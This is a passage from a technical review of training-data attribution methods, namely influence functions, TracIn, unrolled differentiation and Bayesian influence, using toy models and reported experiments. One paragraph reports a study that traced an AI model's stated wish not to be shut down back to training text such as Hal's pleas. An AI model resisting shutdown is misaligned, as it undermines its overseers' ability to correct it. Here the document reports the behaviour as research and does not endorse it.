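The half-trained two-example model shows all the steps. Its parameters are (0.2, 0.2), and it predicts 0.2 for the test point. Suppose we reduce the weight of example A by a tenth, with damping of 0.2 and total losses instead of averages. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

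| Calculation | Prediction | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from (0, 0) until the parameters settle | 1 | |
| Start from (0.2, 0.2) instead | 1 | 0 (warm-start gap) |
| Add the damping penalty | 0.92 | 0.08 (proximity gap) |
| Use the model's own predictions as labels (the PBRF) | 0.12 | 0.80 (non-convergence gap) |
| Replace the curve with a straight line | 0.127 | 0.007 (linearization error) |
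| Stop the inverse Hessian series after ten terms | 0.133 | 0.006 (solver error) |

The first three predictions are well above 0.2 because the model was far from fully trained and training continued. Only the PBRF and its approximations show the prediction falling as example A loses weight. The warm-start gap is zero because both examples are still present, so training from either starting point leads to (1, 1).

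The PBRF also differs from sensitivity. If we train the model further until it converges, it predicts 1 whether example A has a weight of 1 or 0.9, so the sensitivity to this change is 0. The PBRF gives a change of 0.08 because it leaves out any further learning from the original labels.

### Twenty deletions per network

To measure the five parts in real networks, Bae and colleagues trained each network on all its data, picked 20 training examples at random, and ran the whole sequence of calculations with each one removed in turn. The runs from the initial parameters used the same initialization as the original run and followed the same order of data for its full length. They then continued for another 50 per cent of that length, to match the runs that started from the finished model and trained for half the original length. The cold-start figures therefore include some extra training, which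 the definition of contribution would exclude.

They measured each part as the average distance between two networks' outputs on the training data. The sizes can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
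| Multilayer perceptron, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

A multilayer perceptron is a network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. FashionMNIST is a set of clothing pictures. On the image networks shown, the two errors are tiny compared with the three gaps. But for the transformer, a small language model trained on newspaper text, they add up to more than a quarter of the proximity gap.

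Bae and colleagues also calculated how well the influence estimates matched each kind of ground truth for changes in test loss. These are the Pearson correlations on MNIST:

| Network | Cold-start retraining | Warm-start retraining | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
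| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The correlations in the right-hand column are much higher than those in the other two, but the differences between the cold-start and warm-start columns are less reliable. If each correlation was computed from only 20 deletions, two unrelated sets of numbers would often give a correlation anywhere between about −0.44 and 0.44. An appendix to the same paper has the same warm-start and PBRF figures for the multilayer perceptron on MNIST, but lists its cold-start correlation as −0.10 instead of −0.55. Neither value is evidence that the estimates predict retraining.

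The random choice of examples also helps explain why the warm-start figures are so much lower than Koh and Liang's 0.86, since a typical random example has little effect to predict. Koh and Liang tested the 100 examples with the largest estimated influence, and Basu and colleagues showed that less influential examples give worse correlations.

In further experiments on the multilayer perceptron, longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and more weight decay reduced the overall disagreement. Stronger damping reduced the two errors but increased the proximity gap. Unlike Basu and colleagues, Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship with depth.

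Removing a larger share of the data sharply increased the linearization error. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) had similarly found that influence estimates for groups of examples correlated strongly with the actual effects of removing those groups but consistently underestimated them. It left open whether the same was true of neural networks.

### Was the target chosen to fit the method?

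It is partly fair to say that Bae and colleagues chose a target to fit the influence estimates. They derived the PBRF by working backwards from what influence function programs compute, and they prove that a linearized version of it exactly equals the influence estimate when the program uses the Gauss-Newton Hessian with damping. The correlation of 0.98 therefore shows that linearization and solver errors are small for single deletions, but it is not evidence that the PBRF is worth estimating.

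Damping makes the test even easier. As λ grows, the PBRF and the influence estimate both shrink towards the same small step along the example's gradient, so with enough damping almost any smooth network would pass. Bae and colleagues mostly used a modest value of 0.001, but they also found that more damping lowers the linearization error.

Bae and colleagues' main reply is that people rarely need exact retraining. Someone looking for mislabelled data, for example, needs a ranking that puts the bad labels near the top. Both the PBRF and influence functions helped to find deliberately wrong labels in a version of MNIST. Bae and colleagues also argue that influence functions may be more useful than retraining when a network has not converged, since influence functions leave out the effect of extra training. The PBRF also gives researchers a well-defined quantity to compare different solvers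 against.

The reply about usefulness is reasonable, but how well a method finds wrong labels is weak evidence of which counterfactual its scores estimate, because a method can do well just by ranking unusual examples highly.

A better answer to the sceptic comes from another experiment in the paper's appendix, which Bae and colleagues call two-stage retraining. They trained the finished model further, once on all the data and once without the example. They then added the difference between the two resulting sets of parameters to the finished model's parameters and measured the test loss there. This procedure is very close to the definition of sensitivity, and it isn't derived from the influence formula.

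| Dataset | Warm-start retraining | Two-stage retraining | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

These are Pearson correlations with influence estimates for multilayer perceptrons, this time using the ordinary Hessian. Two-stage retraining matches the estimates much better than warm-start retraining on all four datasets. So the influence function tracks a quantity that exists independently of the method, which is an example's effect on further training after subtracting the effect of training for longer. The match is imperfect, and the networks are small.

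Researchers quickly adopted the new interpretation. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of the field, accepts that influence functions give accurate answers once researchers pose the "right question". The answers to that question do not measure an example's contribution.

### The estimates fade as training continues

Schioppa and colleagues studied how long an influence estimate stays accurate during further training. They proved that, even if the loss is not convex, a small change in an example's weight only slightly moves a stationary point (a point where the gradient is zero), provided the Hessian is invertible. But a new training run is not guaranteed to end at that nearby point.

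They then bounded how far apart two runs can drift if they start at the same parameters and use the same data order, but one gives slightly different weight to some examples. Let S be the sum of the learning rates over all the steps so far, and ε the change in weight. The distance between the two sets of parameters is at most

CεS(1 + exp(2AS))

where C limits how much the reweighting changes the gradient, and A limits how quickly the loss and its gradient vary as the parameters move. If A is 10, the exponential is about 7 when S is 0.1 and about 22,000 when S is 0.5. A first-order estimate relies on the distance staying roughly proportional to ε, and the bound stops guaranteeing this in any useful sense as training goes on.

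Schioppa and colleagues tested whether the runs really separate as fast as the upper bound allows. They used the language model BERT, which they fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Starting from a checkpoint, they gave extra weight to 16 training examples and continued training. The distance between the runs grew exponentially in both models.

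To test how accurate the estimates were, they chose 32 training examples and 16 test examples, slightly reduced the weight of each training example in turn, and continued training. After every step, they correlated the 512 actual changes in test loss with influence scores from the starting checkpoint. They repeated the experiment nine times. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and stayed near zero. For the ResNet, it was never as high and declined steadily.

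These results help explain the puzzle that Basu and colleagues left. Influence estimates can be inaccurate even when training starts from the finished model, because they describe only the beginning of further training. The influence estimate for the penalized two-example model also matched only about five steps, but for a different reason. Its parameters moved slowly towards a distant minimum, and the runs never diverged exponentially.

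Schioppa and colleagues concluded that retraining from scratch is an incorrect way to judge influence functions, and that they should be used over short periods of training. They tried this by correcting misclassified test examples. For each one, they found up to 50 training examples that supported the wrong answer, changed their labels to the correct answer, and trained the model for at most 50 more steps. On BERT, this corrected far more mistakes than relabelling random examples of the same class. On the ResNet, the success rate rose by only 2 per cent.

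### Language models with billions of parameters

By 2023, influence functions had been applied to models with at most about 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied them to models with up to 52 billion. LiSSA was too slow at this scale because it can take thousands of steps per query, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

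They replaced it with an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers of a network as independent, so the Hessian has one block per layer. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that block still has a trillion entries. EK-FAC builds it from two tables of about a million entries each, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other describing how the gradients at its outputs vary together. It then takes the main directions of curvature from these tables and measures the curvature along each direction separately. After that, calculating an inverse Hessian product for a new query takes little compute.

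The most influential passages differed with the size of the model. In one query, an AI assistant said that it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared strings of words with the query, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the next described a man struggling to survive in a desert. Grosse and colleagues also found that influence fell almost to zero when they reversed the order of key phrases in a training passage.

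Grosse and colleagues used the PBRF as their target. They checked that EK-FAC approximates the PBRF about as well as older methods, but acknowledge that they did not test how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they wanted to understand. They expect the PBRF to miss large reorganizations inside a network during training. They also searched only a fraction of the training data and included only some of each model's parameters in the calculation. The passages about Hal and the desert are therefore candidates for text that would push the finished model towards its answer. The experiment can't show whether the model would have answered differently if its developers had left those passages out from the start.

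### Evidence since 2023

Language-model researchers often judge influence functions by whether the top-ranked documents look relevant. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such tests, whose results are mixed. Chang and colleagues (2025) found that an influence method called TrackStar was worse than a standard keyword search at finding text that states a given fact. In models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

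A low score on such a test doesn't prove that the estimates are wrong about contribution or sensitivity. A document can affect a model's answer without stating the fact, for instance by helping the model learn the form of the question. A document that states the fact may add nothing if the fact appears many times elsewhere in the training data.

Sindlinger and colleagues designed a stricter test. They chose a property of the training text, such as a grammatical construction or a fact about the world. They trained two models from the same initial parameters, one on all the text and the other on only the text without that property, and checked that only the first had learned it. They then tested whether influence functions identified the removed text. They used models with the design of GPT-2, an early language model, and trained them on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, which are words or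 pieces of words.

The influential examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the property itself. The proportion that did varied with the property, the size of the model and the method. This is evidence that the scores carry information about where a behaviour came from. But the retraining measured the contribution of a whole body of text, so it can't confirm the ranking of individual sentences within it.

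Sindlinger and colleagues also describe a test by Dai and colleagues (2026), who used influence functions to look for sentences that help a model learn a grammatical construction without containing it. Dai and colleagues kept all the sentences that their filters identified as containing the construction. Removing the most influential of the other sentences lowered accuracy on the construction more than removing the same number at random. An influential sentence may therefore have helped to teach a property that it lacks.

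The strongest recent evidence for influence functions comes from *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). Its method, ASTRA, combines the two ways of handling the Hessian by using EK-FAC to make the series that Koh and Liang had used converge faster. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps.

To test it, they drew 100 random halves of the training data for each task, trained models on each half with several random seeds, and averaged the outputs. They then added up the influence scores of the examples in each half and checked whether the totals ranked the halves in the same order as the averaged outputs. The rank correlation was around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging the scores from several trained models often raised it to 0.6. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC alone to 0.6. The only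 language model they tested was GPT-2, which they fine-tuned about 1,000 times on Wikipedia articles to obtain the ground truth.

This is far better agreement with retraining than Bae and colleagues found, but a high score is also easier to get on this test, because removing half the data has a much larger effect than removing one random example, and averaging over seeds removes much of the noise. So the estimates can help predict which large sets of data will produce a better output on average, even if they can't predict what one run would have done without one example.

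The importance of an accurate solver is harder to reconcile with the earlier results, because Bae and colleagues found that solver error was tiny. Part of the explanation may be how they measured it. Wang and colleagues found that directions of low curvature matter a great deal for predicting retraining, and that a solver converges last in them. In the Gauss-Newton Hessian, low curvature means that moving the parameters along such a direction hardly changes the outputs on the training data. Bae and colleagues measured solver error by those outputs, so a large error in these directions would have looked small.

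Wang and colleagues also show that stopping the series early acts like extra damping of roughly 1/(αJ), where J is the number of steps and α is the step size. Stopping too soon therefore keeps the estimate closer to the finished model than the investigator intended, and part of the apparent solver error is a wider proximity gap.

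## 2019 to 2025, adding up an example's effect along the training run

An influence function needs only the finished model, so its result can't depend on when the model was trained on an example or what it learned afterwards. A developer who saved records during training can take both into account, and researchers have proposed two ways to do so. The simpler one adds up the changes in the output at each step that used the example. The other also follows each step's effect through the rest of training, because later steps can weaken or strengthen it.

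### Credit for each step

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the simpler method, TracIn. Suppose each training step uses one example. TracIn credits that example with the small change the step makes to the loss on a test case. An example's score is the total reduction in test loss over all the steps that used it, so the scores of all the examples add up exactly to the test loss before training minus the test loss after it.

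Measuring the test loss around every step would mean choosing the test cases before training starts. Pruthi and colleagues avoid this with an approximation. A step on example i moves the parameters by −η∇Lᵢ(θ), where η is the learning rate, so the loss on test case z falls by about

η ∇L(z, θ)ᵀ ∇Lᵢ(θ)

The product is positive if the two gradients point in similar directions, which means a step on the example also helps with the test case. On a small MNIST network, the Pearson correlation between these estimates and the actual changes at each step was 0.978.

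The practical version calculates the product at a few checkpoints and adds up the results, so it needs only those checkpoints, their learning rates and the training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. The choice of checkpoints does affect the results. On MNIST, scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the full step-by-step scores than those from the last checkpoint did, because gradients are small once the loss has levelled off. On CIFAR-10, an early checkpoint was better for finding mislabelled deer and frogs, and a later one was better for finding mislabelled trucks.

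The main test of TracIn was finding wrong labels. Pruthi and colleagues changed the labels of 10 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images, trained a ResNet on the result, and scored each image's effect on its own loss. A mislabelled image tends to score highly because little else in the data trains the model to predict its wrong label. The top 20 per cent of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80 per cent of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50 per cent for influence functions. For both methods, success at this task is weak evidence about which counterfactual the scores estimate.

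The two-example model illustrates this when the output is the prediction for the test point instead of a loss. The first training step raises the prediction by 0.2, the second by 0.16 and the third by 0.128, and each later step adds 0.8 times as much as the one before. Example B's gradient is always zero, so example A gets all the credit, and its credits add up to 1. Each credit is also a sensitivity. For example, the second credit, 0.16, is the sensitivity of the half-trained model at (0.2, 0.2) when it trains for one more step.

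The total equals example A's contribution only because the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so training on one example never changes the error on the other. If the training data contained example A twice, each copy would get a credit of 0.5. But each copy's contribution would be 0, because if one were removed, the other would still take the model to (1, 1) in the long run.

Deleting one of several copies of an example may have no effect, even though the copies matter together. TracIn still gives each copy credit, which Pruthi and colleagues consider an advantage. This is useful for finding where a model learned something. But for someone deciding whether to delete one copy, the right answer is 0 if deleting it would have no effect. TracIn divides up the change that took place during training and doesn't predict what a different run would have produced.

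According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, the step-by-step version of TracIn almost always gives identical examples different scores, because training uses them at different steps. The checkpoint version gives them the same score, which is closer to what averaging over many random data orders would give.

*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) points out that people often use only the last checkpoint to save computation. In the fully trained two-example model, this gives example A a score of 0 because its gradient has vanished. A score from the last checkpoint alone is better understood as an estimate of the finished model's sensitivity.

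### Carrying the effect forward

The second approach is a year older than TracIn. In *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) imagined a second training run with the same starting parameters and the same batches in the same order, but with one example removed from every batch that contained it. The difference between the two runs gives the example's contribution to one specific model. A separate run for every example would take too long, so they estimated the difference by differentiating through the training steps, a method now known as unrolled differentiation.

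SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent that uses a small random batch of examples at each step. Suppose a batch has b examples and we reduce the weight of example i by ε. A step that includes the example becomes

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η/b)[Σⱼ∇Lⱼ(θₜ) − ε∇Lᵢ(θₜ)]

where j runs over the batch. The parameters θₜ also depend on ε, because earlier steps may have used the example too. Let rₜ be the derivative of θₜ with respect to ε, and Hₜ the average Hessian of the losses in the batch. Differentiating both sides at ε = 0 gives

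rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)rₜ + (η/b)∇Lᵢ(θₜ)

If the batch doesn't include example i, the last term is absent. The recursion starts from r₀ = 0, because reweighting an example can't change the initial parameters.

The first term carries forward the response from the previous step, multiplied by 1 − ηc in a direction with curvature c. With positive curvature and a small learning rate, the response shrinks, because training pulls the original and altered runs towards the same low point. The response stays the same where the loss is flat and grows where the loss curves downwards. The second term adds the new effect of giving the example less weight in this step. Ignoring curvature by setting every Hessian to zero would leave a sum of gradient terms much like TracIn's.

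After the last step T, the estimate is

contribution ≈ −∇g(z, θf)ᵀ r_T

Many papers call this derivative a "sensitivity", although it estimates contribution.

The calculation can run forwards during training or backwards from the finished model. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, run the recursion forwards. This takes little storage, because each response depends only on the one before, but it requires a separate calculation for each training example or group of examples. Hara and colleagues start with the gradient of the evaluation function at the finished model and work backwards, multiplying it by I − ηHₜ for each step. At each batch, they take its product with the gradients of the examples in that batch. One backward pass gives scores for all the training examples on one test case.

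The backward method requires the batch, the learning rate and a full copy of the parameters for every step. For a network with a million parameters and 10,000 training steps, the copies alone take up about 40 gigabytes. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), Bae, Lin and colleagues knew of no exact calculation on a network with more than 300,000 parameters. By 2025, however, researchers could differentiate exactly through much larger runs.

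To test their estimates, Hara and colleagues trained a model on 200 examples drawn from a dataset, then repeated the run 200 times, leaving out a different example each time. They compared the estimated and true changes in validation loss using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orderings are the same. The table shows averages over 100 repetitions of the whole experiment.

| Model and data | Unrolled differentiation | Influence function |
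|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Adult | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression, 20 Newsgroups | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Neural network, Adult | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Neural network, 20 Newsgroups | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Neural network, MNIST | 0.45 | 0.27 |

Adult is a table of census data, and 20 Newsgroups is a set of online posts. Using the training run improved the estimates in all six cases. But even though the neural networks had just two layers of eight units, the correlation was only 0.45 on two of the three datasets. Hara and colleagues had recorded every step, so the remaining error comes from using a derivative to predict the effect of a complete removal, not from missing information.

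They also used the scores to clean up training data for larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Removing the examples with the most harmful scores reduced the error rate, and retracing only the last epoch (one pass through the data) worked about as well as retracing all 20. But in the main version of this test, they retrained normally for 19 epochs and left the examples out of only the last one. This setup suits a score based on the last epoch, so the result doesn't show that the earlier epochs are unimportant for contribution.

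### What the derivative misses

In the two-example model, we can calculate both the derivative and the true contribution. Each diagonal entry of the Hessian is 2, so with a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the response by 0.8. For example A, both entries of the response are −0.2 after the first step. After the second, they are 0.8 × (−0.2) − 0.16 = −0.32, and after the tenth, they are −0.268.

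The derivative therefore gives an estimate that removing example A from a ten-step run would lower the model's prediction by 0.268. The prediction after ten steps is 0.893. Without example A, the parameters stay at (0, 0) and the prediction is 0, so the true drop is 0.893.

| Training steps | True contribution of example A | Estimate from the unrolled derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
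| 2 | 0.360 | 0.320 |
| 5 | 0.672 | 0.410 |
| 10 | 0.893 | 0.268 |
| 20 | 0.988 | 0.058 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

If we leave example A out of one of the ten steps, the model makes only nine steps' worth of progress and predicts 0.866, a drop of 0.027 whichever step we choose. The derivative gives each of these drops exactly. Adding up the ten drops gives an estimate of 0.268 for the effect of removing example A from every step. This estimate is too low, because skipping one step does little harm only when the other nine make up for most of it, and no steps are left to do that when example A is missing from all ten.

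The recursion has the same error. All the curvature that shrinks the response comes from example A. The derivative keeps example A at full weight in the later steps, which erase most of the effect of changing an earlier step. Removing A completely would also remove those later steps.

A full record of training is therefore not enough to measure an example's contribution correctly. Unrolled differentiation accounts for the starting point, the data order and early stopping, but it still measures the effect of a small change in the example's weight. It may not even improve on an influence function when training is long, because Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions then approximate the unrolled derivative. In this model, both estimates go to 0 while the true contribution goes to 1.

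### Leaving out one appearance

Repeated visits to the same example are less of a problem for large language models, because developers often train them on each document only once. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) studies the effect of leaving an example out of one particular step while keeping the rest of the run the same. For a document that appears once, this effect is its contribution to that specific model.

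A training example's data value embedding is a vector that estimates how the example's step changed the final parameters, after all the later training. The dot product of this vector with the gradient of the test loss at the final parameters estimates the example's effect on that loss. The vectors don't depend on the test case, so once they have been calculated, a new query requires very little computation.

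To obtain them, Wang, Song and colleagues replace the Hessian with a sum of products of the training examples' gradients. If eᵢ is the embedding of example i, the recursion becomes

eᵢ = η∇Lᵢ − ηΣⱼ(∇Lⱼᵀ∇Lᵢ)eⱼ

where j runs over all the examples in later steps, and the algorithm calculates each gradient at the moment when training used that example. The calculation begins with the last step and works backwards. The first term is the example's own step. The sum takes away the part that later, similar examples would have taught the model anyway. Wang, Song and colleagues give the example of an early document about quantum computing. If many more documents on the subject follow, the first one has little effect on the final model, but if it remains one of only a few, it keeps more of its effect.

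This method has to store a gradient for every example. For a large model, that would mean millions of vectors, each as big as the model, so Wang, Song and colleagues compress the gradients and use calculations that training already performs.

They applied the method to Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, which they trained on 1 per cent of the Pile, a large text collection. The estimated influence of a batch was high very briefly at the start of training, then low for a long time, and rose gradually towards the end. The late rise makes sense because little training follows the last examples to reduce their effect.

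To check whether the timing mattered, they used another method to select good training batches only in certain periods. Selecting during the early and late periods, which together made up less than half of training, improved the model about as much as selecting throughout. Selecting only in the first 4 per cent of training gave about half the improvement. These results support the broad pattern over time, but they don't test whether any single document's score is right.

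Researchers also disagree about how reliable these derivatives are over long runs. For non-convex losses, Hara and colleagues' upper bound on the error grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. Wang, Song and colleagues derive an upper bound that doesn't depend on the number of steps, provided the learning rate falls at a suitable rate and some other assumptions hold. Neither bound shows how large the error is in practice.

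### Replacing thousands of steps with a few segments

Bae, Lin and colleagues developed SOURCE, an approximation to unrolled differentiation that needs less computation. It divides the training run into a few segments and treats the learning rate, the average gradients and the average Hessian as constant within each one. They used six checkpoints in three segments, covering the early, middle and late parts of training.

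Consider a direction with curvature c in a segment of K steps. By the end of the segment, a response that existed at the start has shrunk to a fraction exp(−ηKc) of its original size. The example's own steps within the segment add a new response, which is proportional to its average gradient multiplied by

(1 − exp(−ηKc))/c

If the curvature is high, this multiplier is close to 1/c, the same as in an influence function. If the curvature is low, it is close to ηK, because the effects of the steps add up.

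A damped influence function has the multiplier 1/(c + λ), which behaves in almost the same way if λ = 1/(ηK). Researchers had usually chosen the damping by hand, and this choice of λ gives it a natural value that depends on the length of training. An influence function with this damping is roughly SOURCE with a single segment, so it can serve as a crude estimate of the derivative through training, as long as the gradients and curvature don't change much along the way.

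In the two-example model, the curvature is constant but example A's gradient shrinks quickly. The exact derivative for the ten-step run is 0.268. Using one segment gives an estimate of 0.39, and using two gives 0.30. More segments would bring the estimate closer to the derivative, but not to the true contribution of 0.893.

In their main test, Bae, Lin and colleagues checked how well the summed scores ranked random halves of the training data, as in the later test of ASTRA. With scores from a single trained model, SOURCE beat the other methods on every task. On FashionMNIST, for example, TracIn's correlation was only 0.20. With scores from ten models, SOURCE came first on every task except CIFAR-10. When they removed one example instead of half the data, every method's correlation dropped sharply, probably because random variation between runs hid the effect.

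Two harder settings in the SOURCE paper show more clearly why the training run matters. In the first, 30 per cent of the examples had wrong labels or values, and training stopped after three epochs. Influence functions did worse than TracIn, although they had done better on fully trained models, and SOURCE did best. In the second, a network was trained on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then on digits rotated by 30 degrees. The task was to estimate how the first set had affected the final model's predictions on digits like those in the second. SOURCE can estimate how much of the first stage's effect survived the second. Influence functions can't separate the stages, so all the images had to be treated as one dataset, and the estimates were less accurate.

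They also removed the training examples that each method rated most helpful for a test image, and retrained to see whether the model now got that image wrong. Removing SOURCE's choices changed more predictions than removing those of the other methods. SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as an influence function when it uses six checkpoints.

### When an example helps and when it harms

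All these methods can give an example a single score for the whole run. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a score can mislead, because the same example may help the model at one stage and harm it at another.

This can happen even in the two-example model. Suppose the test point's label is 0.5, and we measure half the squared error instead of the prediction. During the first three steps, example A moves the prediction from 0 to 0.488, so the test loss falls. From the fourth step on, it pushes the prediction past 0.5 towards 1, so the test loss rises. The sensitivity to example A changes sign because the model has changed.

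The test loss is 0.125 at both the start and the end of training, so the loss changes that example A caused along the way cancel out. Lee and colleagues warn that scores that add up effects over training could hide an example's role in this way, though they accept that the total may still be correct. It is correct here, because without example A the prediction would stay at 0 and the loss at 0.125. Example A therefore contributes 0 to the final loss, even though it was responsible for everything the model learned.

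A sensitivity score therefore applies only to a particular checkpoint. A checkpoint can be sensitive to an example that the model has not seen yet. Lee and colleagues interpret this sensitivity as the effect of introducing the example for the first time. The example's contribution to that checkpoint is zero by definition.

To measure sensitivity throughout training, they use the Bayesian influence function. Instead of a single set of parameters, it considers a probability distribution over parameters near the checkpoint, in which settings with a lower training loss are more likely. If example i has weight βᵢ, the probability of θ is proportional to exp(−ΣⱼβⱼLⱼ(θ)), multiplied by a factor that favours settings close to the checkpoint. Differentiating the average value of g with respect to βᵢ gives

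−Cov(Lᵢ(θ), g(z, θ))

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. If the parameter settings that reduce the loss on a training example also tend to reduce the loss on the test case, the two losses have positive covariance, and giving the example more weight lowers the test loss.

Lee and colleagues sample many parameter settings by taking noisy gradient steps, while a penalty pulls the parameters back towards the checkpoint. They record the losses at each setting and calculate the covariance of those losses across settings. This method needs no inverse Hessian, so they can use it even when the checkpoint is far from a minimum. The penalty plays much the same role as damping.

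They expected the strongest effects when a model was moving from one kind of solution to another. Suppose a fraction p of the parameter settings belongs to the new kind and the rest to the old. The covariance then gains an extra term equal to p(1 − p) times the difference in the training example's average loss between the two kinds, times the same difference for the test case. This term can be positive or negative, and its magnitude is greatest when p is one half.

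Their first experiment used a small network that learned the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. It learned to distinguish animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. Giving the dog example more weight helped the network learn the sparrow during the first stage, but made the sparrow harder to learn during the second.

Lee and colleagues retrained the network without the dog and compared the two runs throughout training. They found a similar pattern, including the changes of sign. The agreement looks slightly better than it should, because the published comparison uses the sampling settings that best matched retraining.

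They also removed the dog for 100 epochs at a time, starting at different points in a run of 10,000. For each window, they added up the difference in the loss on the cat, compared with a run that kept the dog. This comes close to measuring sensitivity directly at successive checkpoints. Removing the dog around epoch 3,000 raised the loss on the cat the most, while removing it around epoch 6,000 lowered it the most. For the sparrow, the most important period came earlier.

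Lee and colleagues found similar changes in Pythia language models. Early in training, learning from opening brackets helped the model learn closing brackets, and vice versa. This effect soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart. They also studied tokens that complete a pair from earlier in the same text, which language models learn to predict with components called induction heads. The influence of these tokens on one another began to strengthen around step 128 and peaked at about step 30,000. Other researchers had found that Pythia models learn to predict such tokens over the same period.

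Covariances alone can't show that timing affects what a model learns, so Lee and colleagues intervened in the training of a model with 3 million parameters. They quadrupled the weight of the repeated-pair tokens for one 500-step window, then continued training as normal. Without extra weight, induction heads formed at around step 7,000. Extra weight in the earliest windows delayed the heads or stopped stable ones from forming, and extra weight from step 2,000 to 2,500 made little difference. Extra weight in windows that began at steps 4,000 and 5,000 made the heads form sooner, in some cases by step 5,000.

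The same change to the same kind of data had opposite effects at different times. This is stronger evidence than the covariances, because it compares actual training runs. But all the runs had the same initialization and data order, so the experiment doesn't show how much the critical period would vary from one run to another. It also reweighted a whole class of tokens, whose effect is much easier to detect than a single document's.

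## 2024 to 2025, measuring sensitivity when only the final model is available

Researchers had often tested influence estimates by training a finished model further instead of retraining it, mostly to save computation, as Basu and colleagues did. But at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2024, and at the main conference a year later, Wei and colleagues argued that further training is the right test for someone who has only the finished model, because that person can't measure contribution.

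Their argument concerns what would count as a correct answer. An investigator who can run the training algorithm can, at least in principle, find an example's contribution by retraining without it, then check methods that need less computation against the result. An investigator with only the parameters and the data cannot run that experiment. As the two-example model showed, the same final parameters can be compatible with opposite contributions.

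Wei and colleagues therefore asked a different question, how sensitive the final model is to the example, which an investigator with only that model can answer by experiment. They thank anonymous reviewers for clarifying that this reframes the problem. Measuring sensitivity does not show how much the example contributed to the model.

### Building the measure

The simplest version is to train the finished model a little further without the example and measure how the output changes. This can give the wrong answer if the developer stopped training early, because further training changes the output even when no example is removed. For example, training the half-trained two-example model at (0.2, 0.2) for one more step without example B raises the prediction for the test point from 0.2 to 0.36. One more step on both examples also gives 0.36, so removing B had no effect.

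The second step is therefore to subtract the effect of further training on all the data, as in the definition of sensitivity.

Training usually shuffles the data, and the order affects the final parameters, so in the third step Wei and colleagues average over many shuffles. Bae and colleagues' two-stage retraining already included the subtraction, but the averaging appears to be new.

Write Δθ(D, ξ) for the change in the parameters after further training on dataset D in the random order ξ (the Greek letter xi). The score for example i is

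aᵢ = average over ξ of [g(z, θf + Δθ(D₋ᵢ, ξ)) − g(z, θf + Δθ(D, ξ))]

This is the average sensitivity with its sign reversed. If g is the loss on a test case, a positive score means that leaving the example out raises the loss, so the example helps.

In their experiments, Wei and colleagues follow Schioppa and colleagues in keeping the example in the data and subtracting a small multiple of its loss from the loss on every batch, rather than deleting it. Suppose there are 1,000 examples in batches of 100. In each epoch, the example appears in one batch with a weight of 1/100. Subtracting 1/1,000 of its loss in each of the ten batches removes the same total weight. This spreads the removal evenly over the epoch, so the result depends less on which batch contained the example.

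On two of their six datasets, subtracting the output of the full-data run left an error that was the same for every example but varied from epoch to epoch. So for their main results, they subtracted the average output of all the leave-one-out runs instead. This doesn't affect how the examples rank for a given test case, but a score of zero now means that an example has an average effect rather than none.

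### A first-order expansion gives the gradient dot product

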